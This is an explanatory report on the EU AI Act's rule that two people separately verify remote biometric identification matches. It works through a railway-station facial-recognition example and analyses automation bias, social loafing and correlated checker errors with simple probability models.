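# Two-person verification of AI outputs and social loafing among human checkers

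## What a second human checker is supposed to do

Two-person verification requires two people to each check a result before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use it for some high-risk medicines, and screening clinics use it for X-rays. Under the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reasoning is that every checker misses some errors, which a second checker may catch. Most of the evidence on whether second checkers do catch them comes from cockpits and hospitals, where people have long checked each other's work.

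The example used throughout is a railway station where a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with photographs of people the police want to find. The software issues an alert that a man in a grey jacket resembles a man wanted for assault. Two officers, Adams and Baker, each look at the camera frame and the police photograph, and each must say whether the two faces belong to the same person. Their colleagues stop the man only if both say yes. This is a unanimity rule, since either officer can block the match. In this report, a checker is a person whose job is to confirm or reject an output before anyone acts on it.

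### How the software arrives at a match

The camera system performs what the EU AI Act calls remote biometric identification. Recital 17, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the software only confirms that the user is who they claim to be.

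The man in the grey jacket hasn't said who he is, so every photograph on the watchlist, a set of reference photographs the police have loaded, is a possible match. The software finds his face in the video and turns its features into a set of numbers called a template. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology briefings, it then compares this template with others and gives a similarity score. NIST, the US standards institute, says most of these one-to-many searches are a series of one-to-one comparisons: the software scores each photograph, sorts the scores and returns those above a threshold.

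In live facial recognition, officers see only the best-scoring photograph, and only if it clears the threshold. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the London force's use of the technology, the system deletes a passer-by's biometric data at once if there is no match. If there is a match, officers examine the two images and decide what action to take, if any.

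Detectives who search with a still picture after a crime get a list of candidates, with the most similar faces at the top. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) assumes lists of up to 200 candidates, though police may use shorter ones, and notes that more than one officer typically judges them. So British police already use several checkers, without the European rule requiring it.

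A score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, not the probability that the match is right. The British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Pilot*, a page of answers about the force's trial at London stations, gives a "confidence threshold" of 0.64, which is easy to misread as a probability. Other products use different scales, on which a normal threshold may be 55 or 3,500. The chance that an alert is right also depends on who is walking past.

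### Why an accurate system still flags the wrong people

A false match occurs when the system names, or ranks highly, a person who is not the one in the image. The police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they want. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, shows this trade-off. The software compared video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff with a list of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 45, it found 94 per cent of the volunteers when their photographs were on the list, and raised 48 false alerts when they were not. At a threshold of 60, it found 87 per cent and raised two false alerts.

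Some police deployments have used a setting between those, 55. At that setting, the software found 89 per cent of listed people, and for a watchlist of 18,000 images the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 unlisted passers-by. Suppose ten people on the list and 100,000 who are not walk through the station. The software flags about nine of the ten and about 18 of the 100,000. Two out of three alerts therefore point to the wrong person, even though the software correctly ignored 99.98 per cent of the unlisted people. This is a base-rate effect. When almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

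The 1-in-5,700 figure is rough. The laboratory saw seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, in roughly 4,000 walks past the cameras, and divided the rate by ten because the imagined watchlist is ten times shorter than the one in the test. The rate scales with the length of the list because the search compares each face with every photograph. If each comparison has a small chance *f* of wrongly clearing the threshold, and the list holds *N* photographs, an unlisted passer-by sets off an alert with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when the result is small. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, and NIST cautions that a significant minority of algorithms do not search this way. For those that do, 100,000 faces and 18,000 photographs make 1.8 billion comparisons, so 18 false alerts amount to one mistake in 100 million.

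Police figures show how much the share of false alerts depends on the crowd. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition systems in 2024–25 were true. The ten false ones amount to about one in 200 alerts, or one for every 330,000 faces. The British Transport Police had nearly the same rate per face in their station trial, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). But the station cameras produced no correct alerts, so their only alert was wrong. One alert is very little to judge a system by, and the difference reflects crowds and watchlists more than software. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police also had just one false alert, from more than 470,000 people walking past, while making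 an arrest every 35 minutes.

An officer who confirmed every one of the Metropolitan Police's alerts without looking would have been right 2,067 times and wrong ten times. That record would look like skill, even though the officer had missed all ten of the errors a checker is there to find. A long run of true alerts also gives officers little practice at spotting false ones and little reason to expect the next one.

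The ten are also unlikely to be easy, because a search picks, out of thousands of photographs, the one most like the passer-by. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a man on the watchlist who turned out to be his brother. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match. The officers still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The case shows that a checker's doubt doesn't protect anyone unless it stops the action. It is not evidence that checkers trust a machine too much, since these officers doubted its match.

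Better software will reduce false matches, but people like Adams and Baker will still have some to catch for the foreseeable future. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Idemia algorithm, the right person came first in all 3,513 searches for someone who was in the database, and the algorithm made no errors of either kind over a wide range of thresholds. But the photographs in that test were mostly sharp and well framed, and the database held about 180,000 images. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, by POST's count, and the pictures that detectives submit may come from poor CCTV.

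### Leaning on the machine and on each other

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that it leads to. A commission error is following a wrong output even though other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

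Commission errors can do great harm even without artificial intelligence. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence to the contrary, those who relied on the system preferred to believe that hundreds of people were stealing rather than that the software was faulty. At the station, Adams makes a commission error if she sees that the ears do not match but confirms the alert anyway because the software found a match.

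At the threshold of 55, the software gives no alert for about one in ten listed people who walk past at the station, and an officer who has stopped watching the crowd because they rely on the software will miss those people too. This is an omission error, and two-person verification cannot prevent it because verification begins only after the software reports a match.

People also rely on one another to do the work. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. For example, a student who writes careful essays on her own might hand in a hasty paragraph for a group project. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less accountable for an outcome because others share the duty. When the lift breaks down in a block of flats, for instance, nobody rings the landlord because each resident assumes somebody else has.

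Loafing and diffusion of responsibility often occur together, but loafing is a drop in effort, while diffusion is a drop in how answerable people feel. Baker might feel that a wrongful stop would be only half his fault and still study the pictures closely, out of habit or professional pride. Or he might feel fully answerable but loaf because he thinks Adams has better eyes and his own effort will change nothing.

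Human redundancy means giving two or more people the same task so that one can catch what another misses, much as engineers fit spare parts to machines so that one can take over when another breaks. In parallel redundancy, people work at the same time, like two volunteers who each count the takings of a village fair and then compare totals. In sequential redundancy, one follows the other, as when an editor reads an article that the reporter has already proofread. The British Transport Police's trial is sequential, with two levels of human judgement before anyone approaches a passer-by. The officers on the station floor carry out the second check and decide whether to engage.

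The order of work affects what the later checker knows. If Baker receives only the matches Adams has confirmed, he can infer her verdict when an alert arrives on his handheld device, even if nobody mentions it. The comparison with engineering starts to fail here, because a spare pump cannot be influenced by the pump before it.

### Less effort and the same mistake

Baker's check can fail to add anything to Adams's in two ways. He can try less because she is checking too, or he can try his hardest and still make the same mistake she did.

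Suppose the man in the grey jacket is the wanted man's brother. Adams spends five minutes in a quiet room comparing the hairline and the set of the eyes in the two pictures. Baker does the same in another room, and neither knows what the other has decided. But the camera was above the man, and a shadow covers his jaw, the one feature in which the brothers clearly differ. Both officers wrongly confirm the match, though neither shirked. They had the same two pictures, which the software had paired because the faces are alike, and both knew that it had raised an alert. A third officer who checked the same pictures as carefully would quite possibly have made the same mistake.

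Suppose instead that the faces differ plainly and the wanted man is about fifteen years older. Adams thinks little of the software, which has already sent her after the wrong person twice this week. She would study the pictures if she were working alone, but because Baker is going to look at them too, she only glances at the screen and presses "confirm". Baker shares her low opinion of the software, but he assumes Adams has looked properly, so he also presses "confirm". They made the mistake because each relied on the other to look carefully, not because they trusted the software. The same haste could as easily have led them both to reject a true match and let a wanted man board his train.

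These two afternoons look identical on paper, each with two confirmations and a wrongful stop, but they call for different remedies. If a supervisor promised to review each verdict under the name of the officer who gave it, Adams and Baker might well look harder, which would have been enough when the faces were fifteen years apart. Looking harder would have done little to tell the brothers apart. For that, the officers needed some fact about the man that did not come from the software, or a picture that showed the jaw, though a better picture only helps if the officers look at it.

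A check can fail in both ways at once. If Baker sees that Adams has confirmed the match, he may look less carefully because she has already looked, and he may also see a likeness because she saw one. Relying on the software can reduce effort too. Kahn and colleagues list lowered vigilance among the effects of automation bias. Unlike social loafing, this effect doesn't depend on having a colleague. An officer who barely glances at alerts because the software is usually right will do the same when working alone, whereas one who was loafing will start to look properly.

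## What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph contains the two-person rule. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, an organisation may take "no action or decision" based on a match unless at least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will not apply until the end of 2027, and courts and standards bodies have much to settle about its wording before then.

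### What the two officers must do

An arrest is an action, and so is walking up to the man in the grey jacket to ask his name, because the clause sets no minimum level of seriousness. British officers questioned Shaun Thompson although they doubted the match. The Act does not apply to British police, but if it did, Article 14(5) would have prohibited them from questioning him based on a match they had not confirmed. Officers covered by the Act can still approach someone for another reason, such as seeing him pick a pocket. It is less clear whether Baker may follow the man in the grey jacket along the platform to get a better look at his jaw. If following him counts as an action, the rule stops Baker from collecting the evidence he needs to verify the match.

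The rule restricts the police only when they act on a match. If a checker wrongly rejects a true match and a wanted man gets away as a result, nobody has broken the law.

"Verified and confirmed" describes two steps, checking whether a match is right and then declaring that it is. When Baker glances at the screen and presses "confirm", he confirms the match without verifying it. Article 14 doesn't define verification, so comparing the two pictures may be enough, or the officers may need something else, such as an identity document. Pictures alone might not let them tell the wanted man from his brother.

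"Natural persons" means human beings in law, so a second algorithm cannot replace Baker. "At least two" sets a minimum number of confirmations, but the clause does not limit how many people the police may ask. Suppose Adams confirms the match, Baker rejects it, and their sergeant then asks a third officer, who confirms it. Two people have confirmed the match, so on a literal reading the police may stop the man. Adams and Baker must agree only because their own force treats one "no" as final.

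Baker needs competence and training to judge a match, and authority for his judgement to count. A trainee whose sergeant routinely overrules him has little authority, even if he is good at comparing faces. Article 14 sets no test or pass mark for any of these qualities, but it does require that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

### Which systems the rule covers

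The two-person rule applies only to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers remote biometric identification, which includes the station camera. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of systems that point 1(a) does and does not cover.

The EU AI Act's two-person verification requirement does not cover an automated passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport. This is a one-to-one check, like unlocking a phone by face. If the gate also searched for the face in a criminal database, the Commission would treat it as remote biometric identification. The Act excludes one-to-one verification because, according to Recital 17, it is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, whereas remote systems may process the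 data of large numbers of people who take no active part. The gate also has fewer chances to produce a false match, because it makes one comparison per traveller, while a remote identification camera makes thousands per passer-by.

In the Commission's reading, the two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not cover every system that compares one face with many. A camera at a stadium entrance that checks each arriving fan against a list of banned people falls outside it, because the fans knowingly step in front of the camera. A police search that compares an arrested suspect's custody photograph with a database is also outside the rule. A posed photograph is less likely to produce a false match than a blurred one from a ceiling camera, but a false match is still possible when the list is long. The rule does cover cameras on the stadium's walls if someone uses them after a fight to search a database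 for the people involved.

Software that followed the man through the station by the colour of his jacket would also fall outside the requirement, since the colour of a jacket is not biometric data.

A system's maker can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting files into folders. The station software does not seem to qualify for this exemption. In the Commission's view, scoring or ranking material for a person to assess goes beyond narrow procedural work, and producing a specific evaluation of a case goes beyond preparatory work.

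### Who designs the check and who carries it out

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the station example, these are the software company and the police. The provider must either build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For instance, it could design the software to withhold an alert from officers on the platform until two people with different log-ins have confirmed it, or it could instead write the two-person check into the instructions.

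According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 26*, the police must follow those instructions and assign the checking to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They are otherwise free to organise their staff. The software company therefore decides whether Adams's verdict appears on Baker's screen. The police decide how much time Baker gets to look and whether Adams is his boss.

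This division makes it harder to prevent automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider alone, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and has motivational and organisational causes as well as technical ones. For example, a software company can add an on-screen warning but cannot shorten Baker's shift. The duty also covers only awareness, and experiments with flight crews have examined whether awareness makes people catch more errors.

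Article 14 does not mention social loafing, which is surprising because it assigns two people to the same task. A warning about automation bias would not have helped Adams and Baker on the afternoon when both had a low opinion of the software and each relied on the other to check.

### How the clause changed

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required at least two people to have "verified and confirmed" a match. The Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, added the word "separately" and an exemption for police and border work in its December 2022 version. The European Parliament added "competence, training and authority" in its June 2023 version. The final Act of 2024 kept all these additions.

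Recital 73 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the two-person rule by the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match for the person concerned. It justifies the exemption by the "specificities" of law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, without specifying them. It gives no reason for requiring the two people to verify the match "separately".

There is also little explanation of why the Act mentions automation bias, a term already in the Commission's original draft. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments on keeping humans involved. Recital 73 does not include the warning or mention the experiments.

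Negotiators also argued over which systems to cover. At one stage, a Council text dropped the words "remote" and "at a distance" from the definition, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics community breaks down details of AI Act proposals in EAB workshop*. That wider definition might have required two checkers for the camera at the stadium entrance. The final Act restored both terms. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, pressed the Parliament to reject every exemption affecting migrants and refugees. The two-person rule still kept its exemption for migration and asylum.

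### Three meanings of "separately"

Suppose Adams has compared the two pictures and confirmed the match. Baker could countersign, trusting that she has looked properly. He could compare the pictures himself, knowing what she decided. Or he could compare them without either of them knowing the other's verdict.

Countersigning does not satisfy Article 14(5), which requires at least two people to have verified the match, because a second person who only countersigns has verified nothing. Recital 73 refers to "the separate verifications by the different persons", and the plural does not fit one examination with two signatures. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unsigned web commentary with no legal weight, also rejects countersigning.

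The 2021 wording would have let Adams and Baker verify the match by studying one screen together and agreeing on an answer. The Council added the word "separately", which must rule out at least this arrangement, since it would otherwise add nothing to the requirement.

So Baker must at least examine the match himself. The Act leaves open whether he may know Adams's verdict while he does so. A lawyer for someone the police wrongly stopped could argue that Baker's check was not separate if Adams's "yes" was on his screen. The police could reply that legislators would have written it into the law if they wanted the first verdict hidden, and neither the article nor the recital mentions hiding anything. The police have the stronger argument on the wording alone, but a judge who considered the purpose of the second check might well side with the lawyer.

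Recital 73 contains further points about the check, but none of them settles the matter. (Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own.) The two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Adams can therefore run the software and act as first checker, and Baker, her colleague at the next desk, can be the second. Even if she sees every alert before he does, the software can still hide her verdict from him.

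The recital also warns against "unnecessary burden or delays". A blinded check, which hides a colleague's verdict, need not take any longer than an unblinded one. If both officers receive the alert at the same time, neither has to wait for the other, and the check may be faster than one in which Baker receives only the matches Adams has confirmed.

Finally, under the recital it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs, which spares the officers from filling in a form for every alert. Two officers must still carry out separate verifications.

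In all three versions of the check, the officers know that the software has found a match, because their task is to verify it, and nothing in Article 14 requires the provider to hide this. Even on the strictest reading, Adams and Baker would both see the cue that helped to mislead them about the brothers. Only experiments can show how much it would help to hide that cue from them, or to hide their answers from each other.

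Standards bodies may settle what "separately" means in practice before any court does. European standards committees are drafting technical standards for the Act, and if the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, has a clause headed "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" for remote biometric identification. "Independence" is a stronger word than any in Article 14(5). It suggests that the drafters expect providers to take some step to keep the two checkers apart, though separate log-ins might qualify as easily as hiding each checker's verdict from the other. Another heading, "Testing for automation bias", goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. DIN accepted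 public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the clauses may still change.

### What the log can prove

According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 12*, paragraph 3 requires the logs of a remote biometric identification system to record, at a minimum, when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. Deployers must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

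The items on this list would not distinguish the two afternoons on which Adams and Baker wrongly confirmed a match, since each log would contain a picture, a database and two names. The list does not include what each of them answered, the order in which they answered, or whether Baker had seen Adams's verdict, so the log could not show which kind of separate check had taken place.

A provider can record more than the minimum. If the software recorded when each officer opened the pictures and answered, a supervisor could see that Baker had confirmed the match before the second picture loaded. These times would be less useful for finding the error over the brothers, because both officers looked long and carefully. The draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on the people involved in review, so its drafters may still ask for more than names.

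### When one officer may be enough

The second half of Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it "disproportionate", which broadly means that its burden outweighs the protection it gives. The police are therefore exempt only if a law takes that view. A country could let a single officer act on an alert about a kidnapped child whose train is about to leave, or it could try to exempt all police searches at once. The clause does not specify whether such a blanket exemption is allowed, or how explicit the law must be.

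A broad exemption would remove much of what the rule covers. The European Commission's draft guidelines give seven examples of remote biometric identification, and four of them are searches for offenders or suspects: people involved in a stadium incident, a burglar, someone who appears in images of child sexual abuse, and a terrorist living undercover. The examples may not be representative of real systems, but they suggest that much of the rule's reach depends on national law.

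Private users would still need two checkers. The Act defines law enforcement as work done by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, which does not include a shop's search for known shoplifters. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, explains that the Act does not ban such uses of remote identification but in principle treats them as high-risk. In a country with a broad exemption, a police officer, who can arrest people, could act on a match after one person had checked it, while a shop would need two people to confirm a match before a guard asked a customer to leave, assuming that data protection law let it use the system at all.

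The police face other restrictions, which depend on whether they search live or recorded pictures. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the Act's text, which allows live searches in public places for only a few purposes. The police may look for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and they need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. A watchlist of thousands, like those British police use, would be hard to fit within these limits. The man wanted for assault would qualify only if his offence was one of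 the listed crimes.

For searches of recorded pictures, Article 26(10) requires the police to seek authorisation within 48 hours when they are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect. The European Commission describes the first kind of search as finding out where a suspect is, and the second as finding out who a person is. After a stabbing, for example, detectives may compare the attacker's face with a police database without authorisation to find out who he might be. A false match in such a search can bring a stranger under suspicion. If a country exempted these searches from the two-person rule, they would need neither a judge's authorisation nor a second person's check of the match.

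Authorisation does not replace a second checker, because when a judge decides whether the police may search for someone, nobody yet knows whom the software will identify.

One safeguard does concern the result. For both live and recorded searches, the Act forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person if they rest solely on the system's output. It is unclear how much a human must add. If Adams compares the same two pictures and agrees with the software, the police have her judgement as well as its output, but they have learned nothing new about the man. The standard is higher in one of the Commission's examples, where police use the software after a terrorist attack to produce a ranked list of candidates, but must corroborate the result with other evidence before they identify anyone. Such evidence could have told the brothers apart, and a single officer could have gathered it.

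### When the rule takes effect

The two-person rule was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes after its consultations revealed practical problems that it thought could endanger the introduction of key parts of the Act. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but did not change the wording of Article 14. The duties in Article 26, including the safeguards for searches of recorded pictures, also start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

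The limits on live police searches have applied since 2 February 2025. Until December 2027, a police force in the EU may therefore need a judge's permission to run a live search, but the Act would still allow it to act on one officer's check of the result.

The European Commission released draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They explain which systems count as high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on duties such as human oversight, which could address whether Baker may see Adams's verdict but would not bind the courts. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

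## When two checkers are more reliable than one

The EU AI Act does not explain why a second checker would prevent mistakes, but the usual argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose Adams, working alone, catches 70 per cent of the false matches she checks. If Baker is equally good, he should catch 70 per cent of the 30 per cent she misses, so together they would catch 91 per cent.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does the same calculation and adds a third person, which raises the total to 97.3 per cent. But Cymek warns that people doing the same task are rarely completely independent, so it is hard to judge how much a second person adds.

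The calculation is right only if four conditions hold. Each officer must catch some false matches. Baker must be as likely to catch the false matches Adams missed as any others. Neither officer can make less effort because the other is also checking. One "no" must be enough to stop the police from acting.

Two officers who confirm every alert will catch no false matches. Rejecting many alerts is not enough either, because an officer who rejected 70 per cent of them at random would catch 70 per cent of the false matches but also reject 70 per cent of the true ones.

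If the police acted whenever either officer said yes, a second checker would make wrongful stops more common. Adams and Baker would both reject only 49 per cent of false matches (0.7 × 0.7), so 51 per cent would get through, compared with 30 per cent for one officer alone.

### When both officers miss the same matches

Let *q* be the share of false matches that each officer misses. If their misses are statistically independent, Baker misses a share *q* of the false matches that Adams missed, so the share that both miss is *q*².

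If the matches that fooled Adams are more likely than others to fool Baker, their misses are correlated. Let *P* be the share that both miss. The correlation is then

*r* = (*P* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The top line is the excess of shared misses over what independence would give. The bottom line is the largest that this excess can be, which happens when the two officers miss exactly the same matches. Rearranging gives the share that gets past the pair:

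*P* = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

For *q* = 0.3, the pair catches 91 per cent of false matches at *r* = 0, 80.5 per cent at *r* = 0.5, and 70 per cent at *r* = 1. Baker's contribution falls linearly as the correlation rises, from 21 percentage points to 10.5 to nothing. The correlation can also be negative, for example if Adams is good at comparing ears and poor at hairlines, and Baker is the reverse. The pair may then catch more than 91 per cent.

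Two officers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak. Suppose half of the false matches are easy, and each officer misses 10 per cent of those, while the other half are hard, and each misses 50 per cent. Each officer then misses 30 per cent overall. Within each half their misses are independent, so both miss 1 per cent of the easy matches and 25 per cent of the hard ones. Together they miss 13 per cent of all false matches, compared with 9 per cent if their misses were independent overall. This is a correlation of about 0.19. Putting the officers in separate rooms would not lower it, because it arises from some pictures being harder than others.

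Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether people miss the same things twice. About 20 people in each experiment looked for a letter T among Ls, and saw every picture twice. When the letters were white on plain grey, people missed targets at random, and the share they missed both times was close to the product of the two miss rates. When the letters varied in faintness and the background was mottled to roughly imitate a mammogram, people missed the same target both times more often than chance would predict, mostly when the target was faint. Two different people would probably share fewer misses than one person looking twice, but a blurred frame from a ceiling camera is more like the mottled pictures than the plain ones.

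Nuclear engineers have used an equivalent formula for over four decades. Dividing *P* by *q* gives Baker's chance of missing a match that Adams has missed, *q* + *r*(1 − *q*). This is a weighted average of his usual miss rate and a miss rate of 100 per cent, with *r* as the weight on the latter. THERP, a widely used method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the equations for all five are this formula with *r* set to 0, 5, 14, 50 and 100 per cent. An officer who usually misses 30 per cent of matches would miss 40 per cent of the matches a colleague had missed at the middle level, and 65 per cent at the level above it.

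The weights had no documented basis, and the THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park estimate them by counting how often people who fail at one step also fail at a later one. Their first estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure rather than checking a colleague's work.

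A police force could do the same count. Suppose it learns that Adams confirmed 40 false matches and that Baker also confirmed 26 of them. Baker normally misses 30 per cent of false matches, so if the two officers' errors were independent, he would be expected to confirm 12. The excess is 14 out of a possible 28, so the correlation is 0.5. The force would need a record of each officer's verdict, which the Act does not require, and some way to find out about the false matches that both officers confirmed.

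Adding officers cannot help with a match that would fool anyone. According to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA technical report, redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance that one failure disables every component at once.

### What a second officer does to 1,000 matches

Baker can also wrongly reject a true match, and under the unanimity rule his "no" lets a wanted person go. Suppose the software flags 1,000 matches, 100 of them false. Each officer catches 70 per cent of the false matches and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones.

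| | False matches that pass, out of 100 | True matches rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30 | 45 |
| Two officers, independent | 9 | about 88 |
| Two officers, *r* = 0.5 for missed false matches | 19 or 20 | about 88 |

Both officers confirm 95 per cent of 95 per cent of the true matches, or 90.25 per cent. The pair rejects the other 9.75 per cent, which gives the figure of 88. If the officers also tend to reject the same true matches, again with a correlation of 0.5, the pair rejects only about 66. Correlation therefore reduces both the benefit of a second officer and the number of true matches that the pair wrongly rejects.

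With independent officers, Baker stops 21 more false matches and rejects about 43 more true ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed suspect, but the numbers depend heavily on how many alerts are false. In the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25, about five alerts in 1,000 were false. Baker would stop one more of those and reject about 47 more true matches. In the imagined station crowd where two alerts in three are false, he would stop 140 more false matches and reject 16 more true ones.

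Cymek found this trade-off in the laboratory, where pairs searching simulated mammograms found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. Cymek concludes that redundancy is most useful where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At the station, a false match that both officers confirm is the equivalent of a miss.

### How much slackening a pair can afford

All these sums assume that Adams and Baker work as hard together as they would alone. Suppose instead that each catches a share *p* of false matches alone, but only *k* × *p* in a pair. If their misses are independent, the pair lets through (1 − *kp*)², while one officer working alone lets through 1 − *p*. The pair does better only if

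(1 − *kp*)² < 1 − *p*, which means *k* > (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

For *p* = 0.7, *k* must be above about 0.65, so each officer's detection rate can fall by up to 35 per cent, from 70 per cent of false matches to about 45 per cent, before the pair is no better than one person. The rate can fall by 44 per cent on a hard check, where one person catches 40 per cent of false matches, but by only 18 per cent on an easy one, where one person catches 95 per cent.

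Loafing threatens easy checks more than hard ones because a second person has less to add to an easy check. An officer who catches 95 per cent of errors alone misses 5 per cent, so even a perfect colleague could add no more than 5 percentage points. If both officers slacken modestly, that gain disappears. On the hard check, a fully independent colleague adds 24 percentage points, so the officers would have to slacken more to cancel the benefit.

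People may also loaf more on easy checks. Cymek notes that people doing difficult work tend to feel that their contribution is needed and doesn't just duplicate someone else's. But *k* measures detection, not effort. If two faces are plainly different, an officer who spends half as long on them may catch nearly as many errors, so an 18 per cent fall in detection could require a much larger fall in effort.

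A pair of officers can do worse than one only if both slacken. If Adams works as hard as she would alone, anything Baker catches that she misses is a gain, however lazy he is. A lazy second officer wastes his salary but doesn't reduce detection unless his presence makes Adams lazy too.

Moderate loafing and moderately correlated misses can together cancel the benefit of a second officer. If two officers would each catch 70 per cent of false matches alone, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does no better than one officer working alone once loafing cuts each officer's catch rate by about 17 per cent. If their misses were independent, the cut would have to be about twice as large.

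### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

An extra component can destroy the others. A spare aircraft engine may keep a plane in the air, but it may also catch fire and destroy the other engines. Sagan's illustration assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this, in which case adding engines soon makes the plane less safe. At a nuclear site, an extra guard could be working for terrorists. A second face checker under a unanimity rule is less dangerous, because Baker's mistaken "yes" cannot override Adams's "no" unless she changes her mind because of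 it.

Sagan's second reason is social loafing, which he calls social shirking. He argued that engineers had overlooked it because guards, unlike spare machine parts, are aware of each other. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, sets out the numbers Sagan used: one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero, so there is no security.

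Even on Sagan's assumptions about shirking, a second guard improves reliability. One guard is 75 per cent effective, while two at 60 per cent each reach 84 per cent together. Reliability then falls with each guard after the second, to 83 per cent with three, 76 with four and 56 with five. Adding the second guard cuts each person's effectiveness by a fifth, but it would have to fall by a third, to 50 per cent, before the pair did no better than one guard alone.

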